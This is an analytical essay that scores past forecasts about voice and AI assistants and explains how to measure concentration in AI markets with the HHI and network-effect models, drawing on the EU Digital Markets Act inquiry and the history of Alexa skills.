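When Gartner forecast that 20% of smartphone interactions would go through assistants, its research director Annette Zimmermann predicted in the same release that assistants would make many mobile apps "fade and become subservants". The assumption was that an assistant that knew its owner's habits and surroundings could carry out a task itself. A person would ask for a taxi, and the taxi company's app would become a supplier that the assistant called on.

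Gartner supported this mainly with evidence from China, where it judged that messaging platforms were stalling the app market. It pointed to WeChat, whose 440 million users could pay bills, hail cabs and order products by text. But people used WeChat because their friends did, and it had that audience before it offered taxis. Nobody needed Siri to reach a friend, so WeChat was good evidence that a messaging network can absorb apps but much weaker evidence that a voice assistant can.

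Gartner had a commercial interest, since it sells research that helps companies plan for change, and the release advertised two of its paid reports. The claim that apps would fade had no deadline and no measure of fading, so it can never strictly be proven wrong. Ten years later, though, people still open apps, and many use them to reach newer assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

Ben Thompson made a more detailed case in January 2017 in *Alexa*, an article in his technology newsletter Stratechery. He argued that Amazon was building the operating system of the home, and first explained why operating systems are powerful. Hardware makers that build for the same system can compete only on performance and price, so most of the profit goes to the system's owner. Developers write for the system with the most users, and users choose the one with the most software. The owner also deals directly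 with users, which gives it leverage over everyone else. Thompson called such a position a chokepoint and wrote that money always flows to chokepoints.

Thompson thought Alexa had all of these advantages. Manufacturers were already putting it in lamps, televisions and speakers that competed with the Echo. Appliances cost more than software and last longer, so someone who had bought several that worked with Alexa would be reluctant to switch to another assistant. Amazon could also afford to earn nothing from Alexa directly, because most purchases begin at home and Amazon expected people to buy from it. Thompson sells subscriptions to his analysis, which gives him a reason to argue a bold thesis but no obvious reason to prefer Amazon to Google.

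The first part of the argument held up, since manufacturers built hundreds of millions of Alexa devices. The lock-in was weaker than Thompson expected. Most companies that answered the European Commission's inquiry planned to make their products work with more than one leading assistant, and a light bulb that works with both Alexa and Google Assistant does not tie its owner to either. Alexa was not a chokepoint either, because people could use a phone app instead.

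Thompson's essay also gave a reason for doubt. He noted that Windows had lost its hold on users before the smartphone arrived, because websites worked on any computer. Facebook tried and failed to build its own phone, then became very profitable as an app on other companies' phones. Both cases show that a company can reach people through an operating system it does not own, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT.

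OC&C Strategy Consultants predicted that Amazon would dominate shopping by voice. *The talking shop* (2018) presented voice as the next major disruptive force in retail and forecast that voice shopping would reach $40 billion, or 6% of US online spending. According to MacTech (2018), OC&C found Echo speakers in 10% of American homes, Google Home in 4% and Cortana in 2%, and based its prediction on Amazon's share being more than twice that of its nearest competitor. This assumed that the company with the most speakers would get most of the orders. OC&C told retailers and consumer goods companies to take the channel seriously, and it earns its money by advising such companies.

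OC&C's own figures gave a reason for caution about predicting a single winner. The three shares add up to 16%, but OC&C reported that only 13% of homes had a smart speaker. Rounding cannot explain the whole gap, because the shares could be as low as 9.5%, 3.5% and 1.5%, which still add up to 14.5%. Some homes must therefore already have had speakers from more than one company. Also, only 39% of consumers trusted the products that a speaker picked for them, and picking products is how the assistant's owner would gain power over brands.

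### A sceptic in 2017

Benedict Evans, then an analyst at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, doubted that voice would become the next platform. In *Voice and the uncanny valley of AI*, published a month after Thompson's essay, he separated two problems that most forecasts had treated as one. Machine learning had become good at turning speech into text and text into a structured request, but people still had to build by hand each service that would receive the request, such as flight or restaurant booking. Evans suggested, using illustrative numbers, that outside developers might raise the share of possible questions an assistant could answer from 0.1% to 1%, leaving 99% unanswered.

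Adding more services would also make an assistant harder to use. Evans thought one command worked very well and ten were probably fine, but 50 or 100 would be terrible, because people could not remember the list and still could not ask for anything they liked. An assistant might therefore get worse as more developers joined, the opposite of the network effect in Thompson's argument. Even a perfect assistant would be the wrong tool for rebooking a flight, because people want to see the options.

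Evans also explained why companies wanted the forecasts to be true. Amazon and Facebook worried that Apple and Google controlled what others could do on phones, so each wanted its own platform. Smartphone growth was also slowing, and the industry was looking for a new source of growth. Start-ups often do well when a new platform appears, so a venture investor like Evans had some reason to hope for one. Evans's doubts went against that interest, which makes them a little more credible.

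Evans was right that voice would stay useful mainly for narrow jobs such as music, lights and timers, and that no company would therefore gain much control through it in the next few years. He was wrong about how long the limits would last. He thought that a system able to answer any question would amount to general AI and was decades away. Less than six years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could attempt almost any question without a hand-built form for it. Many people now use such systems by typing, which fits his point about voice.

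### The European inquiry

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an inquiry into connected consumer devices on 16 July 2020. It sent questionnaires to companies that made smart home devices and wearables, and to suppliers of voice assistants and the services that run on them. More than 200 companies replied and handed over more than 1,000 agreements, according to *Antitrust* (2022), the Commission's announcement of the results.

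Some of what the companies described was already happening. Device makers complained that assistant suppliers tried to make theirs the only assistant on a product, or to stop two assistants from running at the same time, and that some would license an assistant only if it was bundled with other software. Amazon, Google and Apple set the terms of connection, ran the certification, and could give other companies' products fewer functions than their own.

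Other complaints were closer to forecasts. Makers and service companies feared that people would think of the assistant rather than the brand behind it, and that they would lose their direct relationship with customers. They also worried that an assistant's owner could see how people used other companies' products and use that knowledge to sell its own, while sharing little of it with those companies. The Commission added that the same data could improve the leading assistants' speech recognition and so keep newcomers out, a mechanism economists call data feedback.

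This evidence has two weaknesses. The European Commission did not try to choose a representative sample, and many respondents depended on the three large suppliers or competed with them, so they had something to gain from stricter rules. The Commission also had an interest, because it had proposed the Digital Markets Act in December 2020 and said the inquiry would feed into the debate about which services the law should cover. The contracts are stronger evidence than the complaints, because companies wrote them for their own business and not for the inquiry.

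The EU's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, sets rules in advance for companies that the Commission designates as gatekeepers, meaning very large firms whose services are an important gateway between businesses and consumers. According to a Council of the EU document, regulators feared "market tipping and durable gatekeeper power" and did not think that punishing abuses afterwards would be enough. Tipping happens when one product takes nearly the whole market because being ahead helps it get further ahead.

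The Commission's proposal left out virtual assistants, but the final law lists them alongside search engines, operating systems and web browsers. Its definition covers software that takes requests in speech, writing or gestures and gives access to other services or controls connected devices. A service normally qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, and its owner is large enough. The Commission can also investigate services that fall short of these numbers.

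By December 2026 the European Commission had not designated any virtual assistant, including Siri, Alexa and the Google Assistant. Its *Gatekeepers Portal* listed 23 designated services in May 2026. Eight belonged to Google's parent company, Alphabet, including its search engine, Android and Chrome. Four belonged to Apple and two to Amazon.

The lack of a designation for voice assistants fits the view that they never became important gateways, but does not prove it. A service can have many users and still not be designated. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) describes how Meta got its Marketplace service off the list after the Commission found that fewer than 10,000 businesses a year used it. Apple's advertising and maps services met the thresholds, but the Commission decided that they were not important gateways. An assistant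 with 100 million users who mostly set timers might likewise have too few business users or not be considered an important gateway. However, the Commission also had less need to designate assistants separately, because it already regulates Android and Apple's iOS and can reach some of what assistants do through those rules.

The virtual assistant category may yet matter for products that nobody had in mind when legislators wrote it. ICLE, a US research centre on law and economics, pointed out that a company offering only a chatbot can become a gatekeeper only if the chatbot fits one of the listed categories. The European Commission left the list unchanged in its 2026 *DMA Review* but promised to assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants.

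### What became of the assistants

Microsoft was the first to give up, closing Cortana's phone apps in 2021 and its Windows app in 2023. It moved on to Copilot, an assistant built largely on OpenAI's models. Cortana had come with Windows on hundreds of millions of computers, but that was not enough to keep it going.

Google began removing the Google Assistant from phones on 4 September 2026 and put Gemini in its place. Apple kept the Siri name but built the version it announced in June 2026 with Gemini models, so the company Schmidt had presented as a threat to Google became Google's customer. Amazon also kept the Alexa name for Alexa+.

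The biggest change came from a company that none of these forecasters had mentioned. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, ten months after the Commission published its final report. OpenAI had no phone, speaker, shop or search engine to promote it through. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which deals with risks such as illegal content. Designation brings duties such as risk assessments and independent audits, but it does not make OpenAI a gatekeeper under the separate Digital Markets Act. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function, about a third of the population.

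Schmidt was right to ask what might replace search, but his candidate was wrong, and a serious one took 11 years to appear. That later candidate did not need to control a device to compete with Google, which weakens the part of the argument that relied on Apple's control of the iPhone.

### Scoring the three claims

The table lists each forecaster's predictions separately for each claim. Several forecasters made no prediction on some claims, and a forecast of who would control the market can be wrong even if the forecaster was right that there would be few suppliers.

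| Forecaster | Few suppliers | One winner | Control of access to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, 2011 | No forecast | No forecast | Siri could draw searches away from Google: wrong up to 2020 |
| Gartner, 2016 | No forecast | No forecast | Many apps would become subordinate to assistants: wrong so far |
| Stratechery, 2017 | No forecast | Alexa in the home: wrong | Amazon would hold the chokepoint: partly right for device makers, wrong for shopping |
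| Evans, 2017 | No forecast | No forecast | Voice would not be the next platform for now: right |
| OC&C, 2018 | Three firms led: right at the time | Amazon in voice shopping: probably right, in a tiny market | No forecast |
| Companies in the EU inquiry, 2020–2022 | No new general-purpose voice assistant soon: right for voice assistants, wrong for assistants in general | No forecast | Three suppliers would control access: right for device makers, unproven for services |

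The most accurate forecast was that few firms would supply assistants. Three firms led the European market in 2022, and Cortana's withdrawal left fewer large suppliers than there had been in 2016. But its accuracy depends on what counts as an assistant. The companies in the inquiry were right that another general-purpose voice assistant would be expensive to build. They did not foresee that investors would put billions of dollars into a different product, the typed chatbot, or that OpenAI would add speech to its chatbot in 2023.

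The forecast that one firm would win was inaccurate. Amazon led in speakers in the US, while Siri and the Google Assistant were the usual assistants on phones. Each firm won mainly on devices it already controlled or could sell cheaply, and its success there did not carry over to other kinds of device. OC&C's narrower claim that Amazon would dominate voice shopping is probably true, because Alexa sends orders to Amazon. But Amazon's share of voice shopping gave it little power over retailers because so few people bought anything by voice.

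The claim about control of access was partly right for device makers, who had to accept the suppliers' terms. Shops and app developers were less dependent on the suppliers. A shop that ignored Alexa lost almost no sales, because customers could reach it through a phone, a website or its front door. A company can control access only if customers use its gateway often and have no easy way around it, and voice assistants met neither condition for most of what people buy.

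By 2026, the suppliers of assistants were themselves asking for access. On 16 July the Commission issued two binding decisions against Google under the Digital Markets Act. One requires Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android's features as Gemini has, and the other requires it to share anonymised search data with competitors, according to Gizchina's *The EU Just Ordered Google to Open Android to Every AI Assistant* (2026). Gizchina gives June 2027 as the deadline for the Android decision, while BNN Bloomberg's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU over the future* (2026) gives July.

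Meta was in a similar dispute over WhatsApp, where it had banned other companies' AI assistants and later let them back for a fee. In June the Commission ordered Meta to give them free access while an investigation continued, according to Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* adds that the order can last up to three years, and that the Commission rejected Meta's argument that assistants did not need WhatsApp to reach people.

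Both cases suggest that the forecasters were wrong to expect assistants to control people's access to apps. The Commission found that the owners of a phone system and a messaging app could control which assistants people were able to use. If people come to book, buy and search mainly through Gemini or ChatGPT, the owners of those assistants could still gain the power that Thompson and Gartner expected for Alexa and Siri. Google would be especially well placed, because its models now power the built-in assistants on both Android phones and iPhones.

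## Choosing the market to forecast and measuring its concentration

About 70% of the Americans who used a smart speaker in 2017 used Amazon's. If the market also includes people who used Siri and other assistants on their phones, Amazon's share was between a fifth and a quarter. A forecast that "Amazon will dominate voice assistants" could therefore have been right or wrong in the same year, depending on which market the forecaster meant. The problem is worse for frontier AI, where published values of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for 2025 and 2026 range from about 490 to the maximum of 10,000.

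### Four choices

A forecaster has to choose a product, a group of customers, a country and a unit.

US antitrust agencies use a thought experiment to decide which products belong in a market. For smart speakers, the question would be whether one company that owned every brand could profitably raise prices by 5%. If it could, smart speakers are a market of their own. If too many buyers would switch to the assistants on their phones, phone assistants belong in the market too. Chatbots are often free, so the test for them is whether a single owner could profitably impose worse terms, such as more advertising or fewer free messages.

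Customers matter because a student who wants help with an essay and a bank that wants software to read its contracts buy on very different terms, and a firm can lead among one kind of customer and trail among the other. Countries matter because the available products differ. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, for example, so a worldwide market share averages over people with different options.

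The choice of market boundaries can reverse a conclusion about concentration. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites a study by Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, who found that concentration in US product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally.

Market share can be measured in devices, users, visits, revenue or tokens, which are the short pieces of text that models read and write and that developers usually charge for. Counting users gives light and heavy users the same weight, as it did in Gartner's survey of assistants. Measuring revenue leaves out users who pay nothing.

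### How the HHI works

If s₁ to sₙ are the percentage shares of a market's n firms, the formula for the HHI is:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If three firms hold 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the HHI is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI, here about 2.6. If the two smaller firms merge, the HHI rises by twice the product of their shares, 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200, to 5,000.

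Squaring market shares gives large firms most of the weight, so a forecaster can usually ignore small ones. Trackers often group small firms as "others". Leaving that group's share unsquared, as Akimitsu does, gives the lowest possible HHI. Squaring it as if the group were one firm gives the highest, as long as none of its firms is also listed by name.

In their joint 2023 merger guidelines, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is above 1,800. They presume that a merger in such a market harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100. The 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500. Under chairman Andrew Ferguson, the FTC has confirmed that the 2023 version is in effect. The agencies use the threshold to decide which mergers to challenge, and a firm breaks no rule if it pushes a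 market past the threshold by growing without a merger.

### Smart speakers and phones in 2017

The market research firm eMarketer forecast in May 2017 that 35.6 million Americans would use a smart speaker at least once a month that year. InvestorPlace's *Amazon.com, Inc. (AMZN) Echo Is Dominating the New Smart Speaker Market* (2017) reports that eMarketer expected 70.6% of them to use Amazon's Echo and 23.8% to use Google Home. *Amazon Is Dominating the Voice-Assisted Speaker Market* (Rao, 2017) attributes the remaining 5.6% to Lenovo, LG and other makers.

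70.6² + 23.8² = 4,984 + 566 ≈ 5,551

Treating the other makers as one firm adds only 31 points to the HHI, so it was about 5,600 either way, equivalent to a market of 1.8 equal-sized firms. But InvestorPlace pointed out that many of the other makers' speakers ran Alexa. If all of them did, and the forecaster measures share by assistant instead of speaker brand, Amazon's share rises to 76.2% and the HHI to about 6,370.

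Both figures leave out phones. Telecompetitor's *Voice Controlled Speaker Forecast Calls for 129% Growth This Year* (2017) explains that eMarketer counted only standalone devices built mainly around an assistant. eMarketer expected 60.5 million Americans to use an assistant each month on any device, including phones.

Verto Analytics' *Rise of the Machines* (2020) gives the number of Americans who used each assistant on a smartphone in May 2017, based on software installed on panel members' devices. Siri had 41.4 million users, Samsung's S Voice 23.2 million, four Google apps a combined 25.6 million, Alexa 2.6 million and Cortana 0.7 million. Treating these as shares of one market gives an HHI of about 3,330, with Apple in the lead and Amazon below 3%.

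One can roughly combine speakers and phones by replacing Verto's counts of Alexa and Google Home app users, most of whom probably owned a speaker or similar device, with eMarketer's counts of speaker users. Those are about 25.1 million for Amazon, 8.5 million for Google and 2 million for the rest. Apple then has 34% of the combined market, Google 24%, Amazon 21% and Samsung 19%, and the HHI is about 2,500. That is still highly concentrated by the US standard, but less than half as concentrated as speakers alone, and Amazon is third instead of first.

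Small decisions about the data also change these figures. Of Google's 25.6 million phone users, 19.8 million used Google Text-to-Speech, a program that reads text aloud and is hardly an assistant. Excluding it raises the combined HHI to about 2,900 and Amazon's share to 25%. Verto's user counts for the individual assistants add up to 93.6 million, but only 71 million people used any of them, so the average user is counted 1.3 times.

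Measuring phone assistants' market shares by time instead of by users raises Cortana's share from under 1% to about 9%, because its few users spent two and a half hours a month with it while Siri's spent 14 minutes. The HHI is about 3,300 by time, almost the same as by users, so a forecaster who tracked only the index would have missed the change in shares.

### Consumer chatbots

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users across all its products. A month later Alphabet said that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. These figures can't be combined to calculate market shares because they cover different periods. Someone who opens Gemini once in October is a monthly user but a weekly user in only one week of the month. Dividing OpenAI's figure by the sum of the two would give it a 55% share, but if 600 million people used Gemini in a typical week, OpenAI's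 share of weekly users would be 67%. Many people also use both companies' products, so the shares would overlap even if both figures were weekly.

Website visits are easier to compare because one firm, Similarweb, estimates them for every chatbot in the same way. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* (2026) reports the following shares:

| Chatbot | A year earlier | 2026 |
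|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 77.6% | 53.7% |
| Gemini | 7.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude | 1.4% | nearly 8% |
| DeepSeek | 6% | 4% |
| Grok | about 3% | about 3% |
| Copilot, Perplexity | not given | under 2% each |
| **HHI** | **about 6,100** | **about 3,700** |

ChatGPT's share fell by about two percentage points a month. A slightly later Similarweb figure, which PPC Land (2026) dates to 26 May, was 52.7%. A forecaster therefore has to give both the date and the source of a share, since a six-month-old figure may be off by ten points.

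Other units give a different HHI. The analytics firm Apptopia put ChatGPT at 45.3% of the market for chatbot apps in January 2026, Gemini at 25.2% and Grok at 15.2%, according to Fortune (2026), for an HHI between 2,900 and 3,100. In September, ChatGPT had more than 81% of all sessions on six chatbots' websites and apps, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), for an HHI between 6,600 and 6,900. One likely reason for the gap is that people open ChatGPT more often than they open its rivals, which would give it a larger share of sessions than of users.

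Similarweb argues in *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* (2026) that no single market share describes these products. But the HHI is far above 1,800 on all three measures, so a forecaster can be fairly confident that consumer chat is highly concentrated, though much less confident about the exact degree.

All of this assumes that chatbots are a market of their own. eMarketer's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* (2026) reports a 95% overlap between the users of ChatGPT and Google. The overlap alone doesn't show whether people switch between the two as substitutes or use them for different purposes. If they are substitutes, search belongs in the market and OpenAI's share is much smaller.

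### What businesses buy

Businesses mostly reach models through an API, so counts of visits to a chatbot's website miss most of their use. Claude had about 8% of chatbot visits in 2026, but API sales made up about 45% of the revenue of Anthropic, its developer, according to *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026).

Spending is the natural unit for the business market, but it is harder to find than visits because developers do not report API sales on a common basis. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three major suppliers to large companies. If the three had equal shares, the HHI would pass 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market, once they held about 73.5% of spending between them, however the rest was divided. With unequal shares, it would pass that threshold at a lower combined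 share. The business market is therefore highly concentrated unless smaller developers and open-weight models take more than about a quarter of spending.

Spending shares can also lag behind product quality. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes a market in September 2023 in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead and OpenAI held most of the sales. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a public ranking in which users compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them. At that point, OpenAI's best model beat Google's in only about 55% of comparisons. Korinek and Vipra found that OpenAI still led clearly in users and income, but that competition had pushed prices close to the cost of running the models.

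Tokens are easier to count on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models from one account. Akimitsu calculated an HHI of 1,149 from OpenRouter's figures for 20 July 2026, which is the concentration of a market with about nine equal-sized suppliers. The largest supplier on OpenRouter had 19% of use, and no other reached 16%.

Akimitsu warns that data from one routing service do not cover the whole market. The service's customers chose a tool designed to make switching between models easy, so they probably spread their requests more widely than a bank that has a contract with one supplier. Measuring share by tokens also gives more weight to cheap models. Suppose one developer sells 80 trillion tokens at $0.50 per million and another sells 20 trillion at $10 per million. The first has 80% of the tokens but earns $40 million, while the second earns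 $200 million, or 83% of the revenue.

### One list of models, two very different figures

Akimitsu also measured concentration among the organisations that produce frontier models, using a list from the research group Epoch AI. An organisation's share is the number of models it released in a year divided by the total, which was 164 in 2025. The HHI by developer is about 490, equivalent to 20 equal-sized developers. Grouping the same kind of data by the developer's country gave an HHI of 5,539 for 2026.

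A market can have a low Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) by developer and a high one by country. The index sums squared market shares, and adding shares together before squaring them raises the total. If 20 developers each have 5% of the market, the HHI by developer is 500. If ten of them are Chinese and ten are American, each country has 50% and the HHI by country is 5,000, although no firm has grown.

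The 5,539 is less reliable than the 490 because it covers only part of 2026, when the list had 23 models. A split of 16, 6 and 1 between three countries gives this figure, and if the leading country had released one model fewer and the runner-up one more, it would have been about 5,200. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 models (48%) and American ones 68 (41%), which gives a figure between 4,040 and 4,150.

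The country figure is a poor guide to prices, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both American and compete hard. It helps in judging how much the rest of the world depends on decisions in Washington and Beijing. The developer figure shows how many organisations can build such models, but it gives a model that nobody uses the same weight as one with a billion users. It also gives a larger share to developers that release models often. OpenAI issued seven updates to GPT-4 in under 20 months, and its share depends on whether these count as one model or several.

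### Cloud and chips

The three largest cloud companies earned 63% of cloud infrastructure revenue in 2025, and Akimitsu reports an HHI of 1,410, below the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. Revenue is a proxy here for the computing capacity that AI developers need, but it includes ordinary business computing and leaves out data centres that companies build for their own use. A few owners could therefore hold far more of the capacity suited to AI than the HHI suggests.

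Chips are much more concentrated. One firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run models. Akimitsu gives no index for them, but 86² alone is 7,396, so the HHI must be at least 7,400. Three of the steps behind the chip are also far above the US line of 1,800:

- Three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator, with an HHI of 4,174.
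- The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor, for an HHI of 8,100.
- The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the HHI is 10,000.

A forecaster of the AI chip market also has to decide who the customers are. Google designs AI chips for its own data centres, and a count of chips sold to other companies leaves those out.

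### Use that the counts miss

Measures of revenue exclude free use, so if a company gives its chatbot away to hundreds of millions of people, its share of spending understates its influence over what they read and buy.

Almost no market data include models that people run privately. If a hospital downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, no website records a visit, no routing service counts the tokens, and the developer may earn nothing. Measures of use or spending therefore understate open-weight developers' share of the market, probably most of all among customers with confidential data. Nobody knows how large the error is, but it clearly makes the market look more concentrated than it is.

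When one firm's product runs on another firm's models, a forecaster has to decide which firm's share its usage counts toward. A request to the new Siri counts for Apple if the forecast is about who owns the customer relationship, and partly for Google if it is about whose models people depend on. Microsoft's Copilot raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Counting all of its visits, at most 2% of the total, for OpenAI would raise the web HHI by at most 215. But Besanson notes that Microsoft moved to using several developers' models in March 2026, so no simple rule assigns those visits correctly.

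A supplier may also compete with its own customers. Anthropic sells its coding tool, Claude Code, against rival tools that run on Claude. Besanson's mathematical model shows when such a supplier would gain by giving rivals slower service or withholding its best model. Doing so wins customers for the supplier's own product but reduces its API sales, and the loss is larger if rivals can easily switch to another developer. Market shares of coding tools would not reveal this power, because ten tools with 10% each might all depend on one model.

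### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Measure to use | Latest figure | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots do people visit? | Web visits | ChatGPT 53.7%, Gemini 26.7% (2026) | About 3,700 |
| Which chatbot do people turn to most often? | Web and app sessions | ChatGPT over 81% (September 2026) | 6,600–6,900 |
| Who could raise prices for businesses? | API spending | Three major suppliers (April 2026) | Above 1,800 if they hold 73.5% |
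| What do software developers choose when switching is easy? | Tokens on OpenRouter | Largest supplier 19% (July 2026) | 1,149 |
| How many organisations can build frontier models? | Releases by developer | 164 models (2025) | About 490 |
| Which countries does the world depend on? | Releases by country | China 48%, US 41% (2025) | 4,040–4,150 |
| Who could hold back computing power? | Cloud revenue | Top three 63% (2025) | 1,410 |
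| Who could hold back chips? | Sales of AI accelerators | Largest supplier 86% (2025) | At least 7,400 |

A forecast of change needs the same measure at the start and the end. ChatGPT's 52.7% in May 2026 is a share of web visits, while its 81% in September is a share of sessions, so the difference between them is not evidence that the market tipped towards OpenAI over the summer.

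## Testing for network effects

Thompson's case for Alexa as the operating system of the home relied on a network effect, a loop in which users and developers attract each other. People now make the same argument about ChatGPT. Such a loop gives one firm the whole market only if users value the benefits they get from each other more than the differences between products.

### How users attract more users

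Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985) distinguishes direct from indirect network effects. Direct effects come from other users, as with telephones, while indirect effects come from the software that developers write for a popular type of computer.

Compatibility determines which users count toward a network effect. A record plays on any maker's stereo, so buyers have no reason to care how many other people own the same brand. If one version of a skill had run on every voice assistant, Alexa's larger number of users would have given it no advantage in skills.

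Expectations matter too, because people often choose a product before they know how many others will. In Katz and Shapiro's model, if buyers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, which leads it to dominate. With the same costs and tastes but different expectations, several firms survive. A widely believed forecast that one firm will dominate can therefore help bring that about.

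Rochet and Tirole (2002), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, studied firms that need two groups of customers at once, such as a console maker that needs both players and game developers. Neither group wants to join before the other, so the firm often subsidises one and earns its money from the other. Console makers sell cheaply to players and collect royalties from developers, while makers of computer operating systems subsidise developers and charge users.

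Armstrong (2005), in *Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, added a case that matters for control of access. Suppose each traveller uses only one assistant, and a hotel chain wants to reach all travellers. The chain has to be on every assistant, so each assistant's owner can charge it a high fee, even if several assistants share the market equally. If travellers instead use several assistants at once (multihoming), the chain can refuse the most expensive one and still reach them.

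Data feedback works differently, because users benefit from what the firm learns and not from each other's presence. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) distinguishes learning across users from learning within one user. When more drivers use Google Maps, its traffic predictions improve for every driver. When a household uses a Nest thermostat, the thermostat learns that household's preferences, which doesn't improve it for other households. Only learning across users creates a kind of network effect. Learning within one user creates a switching cost, because it makes leaving harder for that person.

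In Hagiu and Wright's model, two firms compete on price, and each firm's product improves as it serves more customers, up to a limit. When the firms learn only across users, a firm that wins the customers in one period also wins them in every later one. But the firm with more data does not always win at the start. Suppose the incumbent's product is worth $10 a month and learning can add at most $4, while an entrant's is worth $9 and learning can add $7. The entrant's product can eventually be worth $16 against the incumbent's $14, so the entrant may profit from selling below cost until it has caught up.

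### How strong the effect has to be

A small model shows when network effects produce a single winner. It simplifies a model that Belleflamme and Peitz (2016) set out in *Platforms and network effects*, following Armstrong.

Two assistants have the same price and sit at opposite ends of a line one unit long. Users are spread evenly along the line, and each chooses one assistant. A user at distance x from the leader loses t·x by choosing it, or t·(1 − x) by choosing the rival, so t measures how strongly people prefer one product's style to the other's. The leader's quality advantage is q. Each user also gains a network benefit, equal to a multiplied by the share of users who chose the same assistant. If the leader's share is s, the two choices are worth:

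Leader: q + a·s − t·x

Rival: a·(1 − s) − t·(1 − x)

Everyone closer to the leader than the user who finds the two equally good will choose the leader, so that user's position x equals s. Setting the two values equal gives:

q + a(2s − 1) = t(2s − 1)

s = 1/2 + q / (2(t − a))

The table shows the result when t = 1 and q = 0.1.

| Network benefit a | Leader's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 5,050 |
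| 0.2 | 56% | 5,078 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 5,200 |
| 0.8 | 75% | 6,250 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 10,000 |

The leader's product is equally good in every row. A weak network effect barely changes the leader's share, and most of the change comes as a approaches t. With a small quality lead q, the market tips at a = t − q, slightly before a reaches t.

If a is well above t, the better product may lose. At a = 1.2 the formula gives 25%, but this is now a threshold. If users expect the better product to have more than 25% of the market, more of them join until it has the whole market. If they expect less, the worse product takes the whole market.

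Compatibility between assistants weakens the network effect. If users of one assistant get a fraction c of the network benefit from users of the other, a in the formula becomes a(1 − c). With a = 0.8 and c = 0.75, a(1 − c) is 0.2, and the leader's share falls from 75% to 56%.

Belleflamme and Peitz found that a market with two groups tips when the product of the groups' gains from each other exceeds the product of their strengths of preference. If users gain almost nothing from more developers, the first product is close to zero and the market does not tip, even if developers gain a lot from more users.

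The model leaves out multihoming, even though multihoming makes tipping less likely. It also assumes that every extra user adds the same benefit. *Asymmetric Platform Oligopoly* (Peitz, 2025) instead assumes that benefits grow with the logarithm of the number of users, so growing from one million to two million users adds as much as growing from 100 million to 200 million. In that case, a lead of a few million users matters much less between two very large products than between two small ones.

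Market share alone does not show how strong the network effect is. ChatGPT received about 91% of web visits to either ChatGPT or Gemini in 2025 and 67% a year later. With t = 1, a share of 67% fits a quality lead of 0.34 with no network effect equally as well as a lead of 0.034 with a network benefit of a = 0.9. If the lead shrinks by 0.03, the leader loses 1.5 percentage points of share in the first case and 15 in the second. A forecaster can therefore estimate a by comparing how far shares move after a rival releases a clearly better product with how much better that product is.

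### What happened to Alexa's skills

Amazon's skills are a good test because Amazon had plenty of both users and developers. The number of skills rose from 25,000 in November 2017 to about 80,000 in 2019, according to Bloomberg, and to more than 160,000 by April 2024, according to an Amazon statement that Siegler quotes in *Alexa, Are We Over?*

No Alexa skill became a hit on the scale of Angry Birds on the iPhone. Mark Einhorn, who built a well-reviewed lemonade-stand game for Alexa, told Bloomberg that nobody could point to "one single killer app". Dave Limp of Amazon thought music was the killer app for many people. But much of the music came from large services such as Spotify, which Siegler notes is built into Alexa and needs no separate skill.

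Amazon tried to start the loop by paying developers through its Alexa Developer Rewards programme, launched in May 2017. A year later, a spokesperson said the company had paid out "millions of dollars" (Vanian 2018, *Amazon Finally Opens Alexa's Cash-Generating Features to All Developers*). A few of the most popular skills could earn their developers more than $100,000 a year. In 2019 developers told Bloomberg that payments were capped at $5,000 a month per skill, or $60,000 a year, so Amazon may have lowered the maximum by then.

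From May 2018, any developer could also sell subscriptions and extra content, and Amazon kept 30%. Nick Schwab, who made a popular skill that played sleep sounds, charged $1.99 a month, of which he kept about $1.39. He would have needed about 3,600 subscribers to match the maximum monthly payment from Amazon. Bloomberg reported that his work could not yet support itself without Amazon's money.

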